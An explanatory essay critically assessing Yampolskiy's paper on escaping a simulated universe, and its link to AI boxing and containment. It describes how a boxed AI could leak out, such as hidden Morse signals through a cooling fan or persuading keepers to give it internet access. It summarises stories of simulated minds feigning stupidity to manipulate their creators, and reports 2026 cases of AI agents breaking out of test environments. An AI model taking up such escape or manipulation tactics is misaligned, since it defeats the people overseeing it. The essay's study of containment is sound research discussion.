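# Roman Yampolskiy's "How to Hack the Simulation?" and the idea of escaping a simulated world

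## What does Yampolskiy's paper ask, and why would anyone want to leave?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that humankind and the physical universe it observes are running on someone's computer. If it is true, there is a base reality, which is not simulated and contains the first computer, and there are simulators, who built or run the program. People have doubted whether they see the world as it is since at least Plato's time, but the modern hypothesis is taken seriously mostly because of an argument that the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003.

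In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) restates his argument that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of mature technology; posthuman civilisations almost never run significant numbers of simulations of their own evolutionary history; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If the first two are false, simulated people with experiences like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Nobody can tell from the inside which group they belong to, but nearly everyone who guesses "simulated" will be right. The argument doesn't show which of the three propositions is true, so a person can accept it and still reject the simulation hypothesis.

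The paper also draws on the idea of AI boxing, or containment, from AI safety. Boxing means keeping an AI in a closed environment so that it can affect the outside only through channels its keepers allow. The worry is that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, would find a way out. An early thread about preventing AI breakout on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, connected boxing to simulated worlds. One participant asked why an AI living in a Game of Life automaton (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule) should believe in any world beyond the grid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on AI risk, replied that the grid alone was an incomplete explanation, because the AI would still want to know where the automaton came from.

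Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts humanity in the position of a confined AI. In *Hacking the Simulation*, Yampolskiy (2022) assumes the simulation hypothesis without weighing the evidence for or against it. He treats escape as a security problem and asks whether generally intelligent agents in a virtual environment could break out. Wood (2023), in *Bursting out of Confinement*, compares an AI confined by humans with humans confined by simulators. Yampolskiy holds that nobody can contain AI in the long term, and concludes from this that a simulation should be escapable, at least with a superintelligence's help.

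Because the question is conditional, the paper can skip the evidence that we live in a simulation. Readers will still care more about the question if they think a simulation is likely, and Yampolskiy collects several estimates of the probability: above 99.9999999% from Elon Musk, 50% from the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and under 50% from the astronomer David Kipping. These are mostly personal guesses. He also lists Bostrom at 20–50%, but Bostrom now speaks of a "substantial probability" and tends to avoid giving a number, partly because it could suggest a precision he does not have.

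In the paper, "escape" covers a range of outcomes. At a minimum, agents come to suspect that they are in a simulation. Further along, they find an exploit, a use of a flaw that makes a system do what its designers did not intend, and learn something about the outside. At most, they move their minds into base reality and perhaps gain some control over the simulators. An escape is assisted if someone outside helps and unassisted otherwise. How hard it is to leave also depends on the kind of simulation. In a partial simulation, outside minds are plugged into a computed world, as with a virtual-reality headset, and leaving could be as simple as the program stopping. In a full simulation, the inhabitants are computed too and have no body outside to wake up in. Bostrom's argument is about people in full simulations, so an escape plan has to work for them.

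### Earlier calls to get out

Yampolskiy describes his as the first research paper dedicated to escaping a simulation, but the idea had circulated on mailing lists for two decades. In a message to the Extropians list headed *Re: Nature*, Ling (2000) wrote that he found it reasonable to believe in a simulated universe, and that if people failed to find a loophole, they should try to get the operators' attention. His message already contained the paper's two main kinds of attack, technical exploits and appeals to someone outside the simulation.

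Wei Dai, whose "b-money" proposal the Bitcoin white paper later cited, opened a whole thread on the subject. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates his post "escape from simulation", on the SL4 mailing list, to 27 March 2004. In a follow-up that Yampolskiy quotes, Dai asked what sort of physics an escaper should expect to find outside, and suggested a prior probability for any possible universe X being base reality:

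P(X) = n^(−K(X))

Here n is the number of symbols in the alphabet of a formal language for set theory, and K(X) is the length of the shortest definition, in that language, of a set with the same structure as X. Each extra symbol in the definition divides the probability by n. With a ten-symbol alphabet, a universe that takes three more symbols to define is a thousand times less likely to be base reality. Dai used sets rather than computer programs to avoid assuming that base reality is discrete and computable. The formula is only a starting guess, because the lengths depend on the chosen language and no general procedure finds the shortest definition.

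In 2016, a New Yorker article about Sam Altman by Tad Friend included a sentence saying that two tech billionaires had secretly engaged scientists to work on "breaking us out of the simulation". Business Insider repeated the claim in *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help*. Friend didn't name the billionaires, and Yampolskiy knew of no public disclosure since. One sentence about unnamed people is weak evidence that a serious project ever existed.

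In March 2019 George Hotz, famous for jailbreaking the iPhone and the PlayStation, gave a talk called "Jailbreaking the Simulation" at the SXSW festival. SXSW's *Jailbreaking the Simulation with George Hotz* quotes him on minds so much smarter than ours that "they could build a cage you wouldn't even recognize". Futurism reported that he also mused about founding a church to direct society's efforts toward getting out. The Irish Times' *Famous hacker raises eyebrows at SXSW with simulation hypothesis talk* wondered whether this was the tech world's version of flat-earth theory. Futurism more usefully asked how simulated beings would go on existing outside the simulation. Yampolskiy writes that Hotz offered nothing anyone could act on, but his own paper does propose an answer to Futurism's question, which is to upload the mind into a machine or body in the outer world.

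### One paper under several titles

Yampolskiy put a draft online on 26 October 2022. London Futurists' *Hacking the simulation*, the page for a podcast episode with him, links to it as "How to Hack the Simulation". The copy on PhilArchive, a repository for philosophy papers, is titled "Hacking the Simulation: From the Red Pill to the Red Team" and was updated on 12 January 2023. (The title refers to the pill that wakes the hero of *The Matrix* and to red teams, which attack a system to test its security.) The journal Seeds of Science published the paper in March 2023 as Yampolskiy (2023), *How to Escape From the Simulation*. A magazine version for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Yampolskiy's *Can we hack our way out of the universe?*, has nearly the same introduction as the draft.

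The abstracts of both the draft and the journal version state that if escape from the simulation is impossible, containment of AI should be possible. The draft calls this "an important theoretical result for AI safety research", but the journal version omits that description.

Seeds of Science publishes speculative and non-traditional articles, with funding from a grants programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Its reviewers are volunteers called gardeners, and anyone can become one, inside academia or out. The journal emails them the manuscript, its criteria for publication and a short form. They can vote, comment or ignore it, and the journal prints the top comments after the article. It recruited gardeners for this paper on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long been interested in AI risk and simulations. In its notice of publication, *How to Escape From the Simulation*, the journal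 invited readers to email further comments for it to add to the PDF.

Under this system, the journal publishes criticism with the paper, which few others do. But people choose whether to vote, so acceptance is weak evidence that a specialist in containment or quantum physics has checked the argument.

### What the paper leaves out

Yampolskiy admits that the subject is highly speculative and says he wants to give the work "more gravitas", so he considers only hardware hacks, software hacks and social engineering (manipulating people who have access), which resemble known cybersecurity attacks. He excludes meditation, psychedelic drugs such as DMT and LSD, dreams, magic, hypnosis, near-death experiences, time travel and religion.

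Yampolskiy's decision to exclude routes such as prayer and time travel is about method and, to some extent, respectability. He does not show at that point that the excluded routes fail, though he later reports that prayer has had no measurable effect. He also does not apply the exclusion consistently, since he later brings back time travel as a way to crash the simulation with a paradox.

The paper also discusses religion as history. Many faiths teach that this world is not the real one, some treat a secret name of God as a kind of cheat code, and some tell of a visitor from outside who comes to show the way. Yampolskiy suggests that technical instructions for escape, if given to people without technology and retold over generations, would turn into myths like these. He may be right, but the myths would look the same if no one had ever received such instructions, so they aren't evidence for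 his suggestion.

### Reasons for leaving

The first motive for leaving is knowledge. Yampolskiy supposes that people outside the simulation are likely to know the answers to our questions about origins, consciousness and purpose. They would presumably know why they built our world, but it is much less clear that they would know where their own came from, since people who write simulations today have not settled such questions about themselves. Yampolskiy concedes that the simulators might be simulated too, in which case a first escape could lead to another simulation, and the person who escaped might have no way to tell.

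Computing power is a more plausible reason to leave, because a computer that runs our world must be in a world with room for it. Yampolskiy takes this motive from a later essay by Wei Dai. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, roughly the view that every mathematical structure exists physically. If that is right, simulations of our universe are probably running in universes with far more computing power than ours, and we might be able to escape some of these simulations by exploiting a flaw in their hardware or software.

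Another reason to leave is safety, because the simulators could switch the simulation off, and someone who had already left would survive. Bostrom suggests, for example, that they might do this to save resources if a simulated civilisation started running its own simulations and used more and more computing power. But Yampolskiy allows that preparing an escape could itself trigger a shutdown.

Ending suffering is the motive with the most moral weight. Someone who escaped and obtained the universe's source code might rewrite it so that nobody suffers. Yampolskiy argues that if this proved impossible, individuals would still have a right to leave. He compares a simulation run as an experiment on conscious beings to cruel research on human subjects, who should be able to withdraw and perhaps seek retribution. The comparison is fair if the simulation is an experiment, but nobody inside it knows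 whether it is.

Yampolskiy's other reasons for leaving include immortality, unlimited wealth, new ways to control superintelligent machines, and "unimaginable superpowers" for doing good. All of these reasons depend on base reality being a better place to be. In his conclusion, Yampolskiy grants that base reality could be considerably worse if someone designed this world around our well-being.

Yampolskiy's most general claim is that escape should be a convergent instrumental goal of any intelligent agent. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to its terminal goals, which it wants for their own sake. It is convergent if it serves almost any terminal goal, as gathering resources or staying in existence usually does. Escape could qualify because it might give an agent access to the computing power outside and reduce the danger of being shut down. But "any" is too strong,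 because an agent that cares only about its garden, and thinks trying to escape might get the garden deleted, has good reason to stay.

### Are a simulated person's goals unreal?

Yampolskiy gives a different reason for the claim. He writes that if this world is not real, only access to the real one would let us understand what our "true terminal goals" should be. He adds that anyone who wants to be effective should work on the real world rather than the simulated one. In the next sentence, he writes that we may be living in a simulation, "but our suffering is real".

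These statements are in tension. If a simulated person's pain is real, then relieving it does real good, and a nurse on a simulated ward is already doing effective work. The moral motives for leaving depend on this, because if what happened inside did not count, nobody could have a right to withdraw from the experiment and there would be no cruelty to complain of. Bostrom doesn't think it adds clarity to say that a simulated world isn't "really real". It would be one part of reality, alongside the computer that runs it and the civilisation that built the computer. He advises carrying on much as before: brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to people and animals.

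Some goals could still rest on a mistake. Bostrom considers simulations in which only a few people are fully conscious, while everyone else is simulated with less computation and feels nothing. Someone in such a world who gave up a career to care for one of these unfeeling people would have relieved no suffering, and learning this would change what the carer ought to do.

The effectiveness argument is strongest when it rests on scale. If Dai is right about richer universes, base reality might have room for far more happy lives than this one, which would give a person who wants to do as much good as possible a reason to try to reach it. How strong that reason is depends on how much anyone could do there and on the odds of getting there alive.

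## What ways out of a simulation does the paper collect?

Yampolskiy sets out a scale of escape, with several steps between suspecting a simulation and reaching base reality. Agents who suspect they are in one look for testable evidence, then for a glitch that recurs reliably enough to use. The glitch may give them access to the source code of their world and of themselves, which would let them edit both. Once they can send information out as well as take it in, they can talk to the simulators. If they move their minds out, perhaps into a robot body, the physics of base reality then limits what they can do.

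So far, humanity only suspects that it lives in a simulation. Yampolskiy grants that we cannot read or write the simulation's code, and he thinks quantum experiments are the best place to look for a flaw. We would gain control over the simulation well before we could leave it, and control would be easier to demonstrate. He suggests that someone with that control could win lottery jackpots several weeks running until every sceptic was convinced. That would be good evidence of power over this world, but it wouldn't show that the winner had ever been outside it.

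The last step is much harder in a full simulation than in a partial one. The mind is a pattern in the memory of the simulators' computer, so someone has to find the pattern, copy it, translate it into a form that another machine can run, and supply the machine. If the program stops before then, the person stops too. The mind must also keep working in a world with different laws of nature. Many philosophers accept substrate independence, the idea that a mind can run on any suitable hardware, but Yampolskiy also has to hope for "physics independence". Copying a mind does not remove the original, so the person who planned the escape might see nothing happen while a copy woke up somewhere else.

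Yampolskiy cites two encouraging examples, a goldfish that steers a wheeled tank across dry land and a Lego robot controlled by the wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons. He also proposes that students load the code that controls a Koopa, a turtle-like enemy in the Mario games, into a turtle-shaped robot. These examples suggest that a controller can work in an unfamiliar body. But people outside build the bodies and make the transfers, and neither the worm nor the Koopa contributes to its own escape.

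How well the simulators guard against escape may depend on why they built the simulation. Yampolskiy expects tight security in a prison or a testing ground for dangerous minds, and little in a simulation made for entertainment. This is sensible, but it is little help in planning an escape, since we don't know which kind we would be in.

### How a player wrote a program by moving Mario

Yampolskiy's main example of reprogramming a world through actions inside it is Super Mario World, a game for the Super Nintendo console. In March 2016 a player known as SethBling turned a running copy into a crude version of the phone game Flappy Bird, using only the game's controllers and an unmodified console and cartridge. Burden, in *YouTuber Manually Creates Flappy Bird in Super Mario World*, quotes him as saying he put 331 bytes of processor instructions into the console's memory.

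A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and the console's memory is a long row of them. Some bytes record facts about the game, such as how far along the level Mario is, and others are instructions for the processor. The same number can be either. If a memory cell holds 96 and the game reads it as a position, Mario is at position 96. If the processor reads the same cell as its next instruction, it carries out command number 96. So a player who wants to write a program needs a way to put chosen numbers into memory and a way to make the processor run them.

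The numbers written into the game's memory came from positions in the level. Hackaday's *Hacking Flappy Bird By Playing Mario* (2016) describes how SethBling stood Mario on an exact pixel and dropped a mushroom, which made the game write Mario's horizontal coordinate into memory. In Burden's account, Yoshi, the dinosaur Mario rides, spat out shells at chosen coordinates for the same purpose.

A fault in the power-up system let SethBling run the bytes he had entered as code. The game stores Mario's power-up state as a number from zero to three. When Mario collects an item, the game uses that number to look up the address of the code to run next. A glitch let SethBling push the number past three. The lookup then gave an address the designers had never intended, and the processor could start running code from outside the cartridge, including his bytes.

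Entering a whole game this way would have been tedious, so SethBling began by making tools. His first few bytes were a routine that displayed Mario's position in the coin counter, so he didn't have to judge it against the scenery. Then he added a bootloader, a small program for loading a larger one, which let him enter each byte by moving Mario to the matching coordinate and doing a spin-jump. At the end, he used a checksum, a number computed from all the bytes, to check for typing errors. After the last byte, the console switched from Super Mario World to Flappy Bird. The whole job took about an hour.

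In 2017 he went further with Cooper Harasyn, who had found a glitch that let players write their own data into the cartridge's save files. They used it to install a hex editor, which shows the contents of memory as numbers and lets the player change them. According to Hackaday's *Super Mario World Jailbreak Requires No External Hardware* (2017), the installation also took about an hour, but the editor stayed in a save slot, so nobody had to repeat it. A player could finish a level by changing one memory location, or add code that let Mario pick up enemies by telekinesis. Motherboard noted that all this worked while the game was running.

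### Could Mario have done it himself?

Yampolskiy infers that a sufficiently intelligent Mario could discover and write the hack from inside the game, provided that his own actions write to the same memory locations as the controller inputs that normally produce them. This is easy to accept for Mario's position, because the game has to store where he is, whoever moves him. But SethBling also plugged in extra controllers through two adapters and kept several of their buttons pressed, and the 2017 installation needed three controllers and some clamps. Those buttons don't correspond to anything Mario does, so he couldn't carry out this version of the hack, though there may be another that needs only his movements.

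Mario's ignorance of the machine is a bigger problem. Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game* reports that SethBling had worked out each move in his notes beforehand, using coordinates in the level to represent bytes. He also had help from other hackers, and other players had already done similar things with a robot that fed inputs to the console. All of them could study the machine from outside, while Mario sees only blocks and turtles. He would have to work out that there is a processor, that his position is a number in its memory, and which numbers are commands. He would have to learn this through experiments, and a small mistake could crash his world. After a crash, SethBling could consult his notes and start again, but Mario would restart with no memory of what he had learned.

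Yampolskiy supplies some of the evidence for this objection. He notes that many of the action sequences fail if Mario is one pixel out of place, and he prints some of SethBling's instructions beside an ancient spell involving a lion cub's blood and three-year-old wine. A list of actions is useless without the exact conditions for performing them, so a spell could record a real exploit and still never work. He also cites a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard scientific methods to the processor of an old Atari game system and learned little about how it worked.

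A Super Nintendo has nowhere near enough memory for a humanlike mind, so a clever Mario's mind would have to run on another machine. But then he would be in a partial simulation, with his mind outside the console from the start, as SethBling's was.

Even if Mario succeeded, he would still be in the console. Flappy Bird ran on the same processor as the game it replaced, so by writing it he would have destroyed his own world without reaching another. The hex editor would be more useful to him, since it would give him great power within his world. On Yampolskiy's scale, both hacks stop at editing the simulation. They do show that ordinary movements within a world can amount to programming it if the designers made exploitable mistakes. To affect anything beyond the console, Mario would have to use its output, chiefly the picture on the television. More than 12,000 people watched SethBling's broadcast,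 so a message on the screen would have had readers.

### Three stories of escape

Yampolskiy quotes at length a story from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which simulated beings called Cellticks escape after sending their programmer a message. The Cellticks are intelligent patterns that evolve in a huge Game of Life run by a programmer called Newway. They work out the rule that governs their cells, realise that their universe is running down, and look for a larger one. Cells occasionally break the rule because Newway's computer is overheating and its memory makes errors. The Cellticks notice that errors in distant regions are correlated, infer that those regions lie close together in some outer space, and gradually map the computer. They decode a little of Newway's language from the program's messages and arrange millions of cells to spell out "LIFE PROGRAM BY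 J. NEWWAY HERE. PLEASE SEND MAIL." on his screen. Newway changes the program so that he can type replies. Later he lets the Cellticks translate themselves into his computer's machine language, and gives them cameras and a mobile body.

This works only if Newway neglects his fan filters, looks at the screen, and trusts the Cellticks enough to run their code and put it on wheels. Clean filters would have left them without a clue about the hardware, and a more suspicious programmer might have switched the machine off.

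In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), the simulators make contact first. The inhabitants, humans with an average IQ of 140, see stars changing brightness, one each second, and the changes form a sequence of pictures. They get one picture every ten years, and by the third they have a good theory of the physics outside, which has three dimensions of one kind and two of another. They decide not to probe for bugs in case they shut themselves down, and study the simulators' psychology instead. After a million years the simulators explain how to signal back. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way into internet access, and trick a stranger into mixing the ingredients for their first machines. They succeed half a billion years after first contact, which is three days in the simulators' time.

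These simulators must be much less intelligent than their creations and, by those figures, about sixty billion times slower. They must also voluntarily open a channel, teach the humans to use it, and suspect nothing. Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how much a fast and clever mind can learn from very little data. It makes that point well, but we have received no pictures like those sent to its humans, the first of which contains over four million bits.

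In *Crystal Nights*, Egan (2008) imagines a simulator who wants his creatures to reach into his world. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, breeds crab-like beings called Phites inside an extremely fast crystal computer. He makes them immortal but unable to have children, so that they will have to learn the physics of the outside world and design new hardware to live in. He leaves them controls on their moon for a real laboratory with a microscope that can move single atoms. Software called the Thought Police monitors for trouble. The Phites soon surpass the six atomic physicists on Daniel's team, create a pocket universe, and pull the computer's crystals into it, leaving Daniel with burns over 60% of his body.

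The escape requires Daniel to be rich and ambitious enough to hand over the laboratory, and sure that he can control beings he no longer understands. He guards against the Phites sending themselves out as data, but they take the whole computer. This is an ingenious answer to the main difficulty of escaping a full simulation, because nobody has to copy or translate a mind. The escape also requires that physics outside the simulation allow a tabletop experiment to make a universe.

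Almost all the escapes Yampolskiy found in fiction are assisted. His example of an unassisted one is an anonymous forum post from 2014, in which humans get into the simulators' network while nobody is watching and email out designs for printers that can make human bodies. Even these humans need outsiders to build the printers, though the outsiders don't know whom they are helping. In all four stories the author supplies a channel between the worlds, which may not exist in our own world.

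### Plans that need someone to be watching

Several of the remaining proposals try to get the simulators to help. Lorenzo Canonico's "Ex Machina Plan" has four steps: persuade the simulators to communicate with us, find a way to do so (perhaps through an avatar), give them a reason to want us in their world, and let them work out how to get us there. The plan sensibly leaves the engineering to the simulators, who know the system, but its first step requires persuading them before we have any way to address them.

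The writer Eliott Edge suggests building a monument to show the simulators that we suspect they exist. His essay, which appears on VRroom as *Breaking Into The Simulated Universe*, imagines a black-and-white monolith or a large statue of Morpheus from *The Matrix*. He assumes that someone is monitoring the simulation, and admits that maybe nothing would happen. Edge prefers a monument to any escape machine because a machine built inside a video game still obeys the game's physics, and the system might respond by adding a stronger barrier. But he also compares us to characters in The Sims, who can't hide anything from the player. If the simulators can see that much, they already know about our books and films on simulations, and a statue would tell them little more.

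Other proposals try to influence the simulators. The economist Robin Hanson advised people who might be simulated to be entertaining and praiseworthy so that their simulation would continue, and Yampolskiy thinks the same conduct might make the simulators more willing to help. Wei Dai suggested that the simulators might let us out because they wanted someone to talk to or play with. Paul Almond described a threat in which a prisoner promises to simulate many copies of the jailer and torture them unless the jailer lets the prisoner out. The jailer then has to wonder whether he is one of the copies. Yampolskiy concedes that it isn't obvious how we could carry this out when we know so little about the simulators.

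Any of these plans could lead all the way to base reality, because someone there would do the hard part, but they all fail if nobody there is paying attention. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, about artificial intelligences that design a batch of watertight simulations and never look at them.

### Plans that need limited hardware

Other proposals try to overload the simulators' computer. The most elaborate comes from a 2019 April Fools' Day blog post by Murat Demirbas. He supposes that the simulation spreads its work across many machines, as a cloud-computing service does. If 100 million people sat still and thought of nothing, the system might pack them together on a few machines. If they all then became very active at once, those machines might run short of resources and skip some of their checks, giving people a moment to look for exploits.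 Though the post is a joke, its reasoning is serious, and unlike most overload plans, this one aims to break into the system rather than crash it.

The astronomer Caleb Scharf suggests that we could build a simulated world whose inhabitants build another, and so on, until the demand for memory crashed the computer running them all. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who tried to estimate how large that computer must be, lists other ways to use up its computing power. We could send self-replicating probes across the universe, or run every possible program. Some programs never finish, but we could still get to every program by running the first for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on. The simulators would find it hard to avoid this work, since no general method predicts what an arbitrary program will do.

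All these plans depend on an overloaded simulation breaking. It could instead slow down, and we would never know, because our clocks and thoughts would slow down with it. In Egan's story, Daniel's team freezes the Phites' world for six months while linguists work on their language, and no time passes for the Phites.

If the simulation crashed, only people with bodies outside it could benefit. Canonico's second plan is to create a paradox that no computer can resolve. Yampolskiy describes its aim as a shutdown and "hopefully our extraction", but Scharf expects that we would stop existing. Yampolskiy says that triggering a shutdown might, depending on one's perspective, be "an ultimate form of escaping", though this counts dying as escape. He adds that it would at least end all suffering here and make the simulators' computer use more energy.

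### Plans that need a copy

Canonico's third plan is to build a simulated replica of our universe, put an artificial general intelligence inside, and watch how it gets out. We could then copy its method or leave with it.

But the replica would run on our computers, so an AI would escape it through flaws in our hardware and software. The AI, and anyone who left with it, would arrive in our world. To learn about our own exit, we would need a replica that also reproduced the simulators' machine, mistakes included, and if we knew that machine so well, we would hardly need the experiment. The replica would also have to be much smaller or coarser than the original to fit inside it, and the flaw we were looking for might be in the detail we left out.

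"Simulation capture", an idea Yampolskiy takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, copies a person instead of a world. It assumes that exact copies of a mind share a single stream of experience. If an AI runs a million exact copies of you, your consciousness is spread over all of them and the original. The AI then changes the copies slightly, and 99.9999% of you is now wherever the copies are. This theory of consciousness is very much open to dispute, and even if it is right, the copies have to run somewhere. An AI in base reality could use this method to get us out, but one that we built here could only move us into a simulation inside our own.

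## If AI cannot be contained, can a simulation be escaped?

Yampolskiy has no working exit to offer, but he does have an argument that one should exist. It starts from AI boxing. An AI that people build inside a simulated universe sits in two boxes, the one its keepers made and the universe around them all. He treats the universe as just another layer of confinement, and argues as follows:

1. No box holds a capable enough AI for ever.
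2. If we live in a simulation, our universe is a box around every AI we build.
3. So a capable enough AI built here would sooner or later get out of the simulation.
4. If it can get out, it can take us along.

Yampolskiy also argues the reverse. If nobody can escape the simulation, even with help from the best AI that could be built inside it, then the universe is itself an example of successful containment. In that case, he writes, AI safety researchers can hope to contain an AI too, at least in theory.

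To check this, suppose that we are in a simulation, and that it "leaks" if some AI built inside could get out. There are four cases:

| Does some box hold every AI for ever? | Does our simulation leak? | Can both answers be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes. A secure box is possible, but ours has a flaw. |
| Yes | No | Yes. Our universe could itself be the secure box. |
| No | Yes | Yes. This is the case Yampolskiy expects. |
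| No | No | No. A simulation that never leaks is a box that holds. |

In the heading for this part of the paper, Yampolskiy claims that AI boxing "XOR" escaping from the simulation must be possible. XOR, the programmer's "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true. He needs an ordinary "or", because the table rules out only the case where both statements are false. Both are true if secure boxes are possible but ours happens to be badly made. He more or less grants this when he writes that some simulations may have a way out even if no method of escape works on all of them.

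With that correction, the claim is defensible but uninformative. If our universe is a box, the claim is only that we either can or cannot escape it. If we are not simulated, we cannot escape because there is nothing to escape from, and we learn nothing about boxes from that. The case for escape therefore depends on the claim that every box can be escaped.

Even that claim doesn't show that we could escape, because it only covers an AI that is "capable enough". Perhaps for every box there is some possible AI that could get out of it, but that AI might need more memory or speed than our universe will ever provide. Weak containment would be enough if nobody inside could build such an AI, and it would only have to last until the simulators switch the program off.

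### Does the research show that every box leaks?

Yampolskiy has worked on AI boxing for more than a decade. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) addressed David Chalmers's problem of how to keep a superintelligence from leaking out of the environment where people study it. He defined the confinement problem, reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from a superintelligence while letting people benefit from it.

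In his essay *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes his protocol will give researchers a little more time. He warns, for example, that an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send hidden signals in Morse code. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something that wasn't designed to carry it. The example is a good reason to expect designers to miss things, but it doesn't show that every possible design has a security hole.

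In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and notes that nobody has formally established that they can. But the lack of such a proof does not show that full control is impossible. Control also covers much more than containment, since people might seal an AI in a vault and still have no idea how to make it do what they want.

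His more recent statements rely on how long containment must last. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he described controlling a superintelligence as running a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced the AI becomes. The argument is appealing because small risks add up over time. If a box has a 1% chance of failing each year, independently of other years, the chance that it holds for n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after one century and under 1% after five centuries.

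The result depends on the yearly risk not falling, though. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year as the keepers repair flaws, the box has about an 81% chance of holding forever. An AI that keeps getting more capable would push the risk up instead, which is the case Yampolskiy has in mind. But if the box has no flaw to find, the risk is zero however long the AI tries.

Yampolskiy writes in the simulation paper that the literature is pessimistic about boxing, but much of that literature is his own. He wrote or co-wrote four of the six works on containment that he cites for this argument. The other two are an experiment by Yudkowsky and a theorem by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Alfonseca and colleagues also describe Yudkowsky's experiment, and take it to show that an AI that only answers open-ended questions might still manipulate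 its keepers. They credit Yampolskiy with a possible remedy, which is to let the AI answer only yes or no.

### What the containment theorem proves

Yampolskiy cites the theorem to support the claim that AI "will eventually escape". But the theorem is about whether anyone can always tell in advance that a program will do harm, so it doesn't prove that claim.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing showed that no general procedure can tell which will happen for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would give us just such a procedure:

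1. Suppose that a checker can always say whether running a given program on given data will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. So the checker's answer about the new program also tells us whether T finishes. No procedure can do this for every T and I, so there is no such checker.

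Alfonseca and colleagues rely on an unusual definition to get from harm to containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program, including harmful ones, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it in every case.

The words "and lets it act otherwise" matter because a keeper who never lets the AI do anything doesn't have to predict anything, so the theorem is no obstacle to him. The theorem applies to a keeper who has to decide what to let out, and it would hold even if the AI had no way to break out. The paper begins by assuming a perfect box and asks whether tests inside it could establish that the AI is safe to release.

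The proof requires the new program to be harmful only when T finishes, so running T must itself be harmless. The authors say it is, because a Turing machine (the idealised computer of the theory) is isolated from the external world. This is a normal simplification in a proof about computability, but it means that what seems to be Yampolskiy's best evidence that nothing can stay sealed comes from a proof that assumes a sealed program.

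Even on the question it does address, the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but many particular programs are easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate methods could at best make the error rate as low as we like, but never zero. They point out that we run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident enough in practice. They reasonably doubt that we could be so relaxed about a superintelligence. None of this makes an AI more or less likely to break out of a box that nobody opens.

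### What leaks from our own boxes can tell us

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems from test environments. These incidents are good evidence that the boxes people build can fail, but weak evidence that a closed universe can be escaped. The agents moved between human-built computers, and they had learned about the outside world from what humans had written. We know of no network that connects our universe to anything else, and no information about the outside from anyone there. The agents also remained in the same universe as the people running the tests.

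The AI boxes in the literature have openings because their builders want something from the AI. Alfonseca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and usability. They object that if people isolated an AI completely, for example in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), they would lose the enormous benefits they built it for. They don't argue that the AI would escape. If AIs usually get out through the openings people leave for input and output, a universe without such openings could be much harder to escape than any box in an AI laboratory. Our universe seems self-consistent, with no sign of anyone interfering from outside.

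Yampolskiy advises researchers to review the known ways of escaping an AI box and look for similar ways out of the simulation. His list includes social engineering, attacks on system resources, new physics, external causes and information leaking in. The list is a sensible place to start, but it can't show that our universe has the features these methods need. For example, social engineering works only if someone running the simulation is paying attention to us, and information can leak in only if the simulation has a gap.

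Yampolskiy quotes Chalmers in support, but Chalmers is more careful. He thinks it may be hard to keep an AI contained in a simulation, "at least if we communicate with the simulated beings", because they might then study our psychology and persuade us to let them out or give them internet access. If we never communicate with them, Chalmers says only that they may take the simulation hypothesis seriously and do their best to figure the simulation out, which humans have already done without escaping.

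Yampolskiy's position has some support. A universe that looks sealed from within could still have an output, since someone could watch us without leaving a trace. Simulators who built our world for a purpose presumably read some results. He also points out that most known software has bugs, and that if we are in software, its bugs should be exploitable. We may also have a covert channel like the cooling fan, because heavy computation here would make the simulators' machine use more energy and give off more heat. But someone outside would have to notice and decode the signal, and like Mario's television picture, it could carry a message without letting anyone escape.

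### Who is smarter than whom?

People expect an AI to escape its box mainly because it would be smarter than its keepers, whereas we are presumably less intelligent than whoever built our universe. Wood observes that this difference is why most people think confinement will fail for AI but succeed for us. If they are right, an AI's ability to escape does not imply that we could escape a simulation.

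Yampolskiy concedes that a higher intelligence may be able to contain a lower one but not the reverse, so we could fail to contain a superintelligence while smarter simulators succeeded in making their software "human-proof". But he replies that we might not remain the most intelligent beings in the simulation. An AI that improved itself very rapidly could overtake the simulators and find flaws that we would miss. He thinks this is especially promising if the simulators designed their security only for minds up to human level. Wood makes the same reply, asking whether the simulators' advantage is "set in stone for all time".

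Nobody has shown that an AI built inside a simulation could outwit everything guarding it, which might include an even better AI outside. The AI would run on the simulators' computer and could never use more computing power than that computer supplies. It might still think better than the simulators, since people can own a machine that thinks better than they do, as Egan's billionaire discovered. But the simulators might also be able to pause our world and study what the AI was planning. Yampolskiy allows that they may have expected us to develop advanced AI and designed the simulation accordingly, perhaps so that we would develop it.

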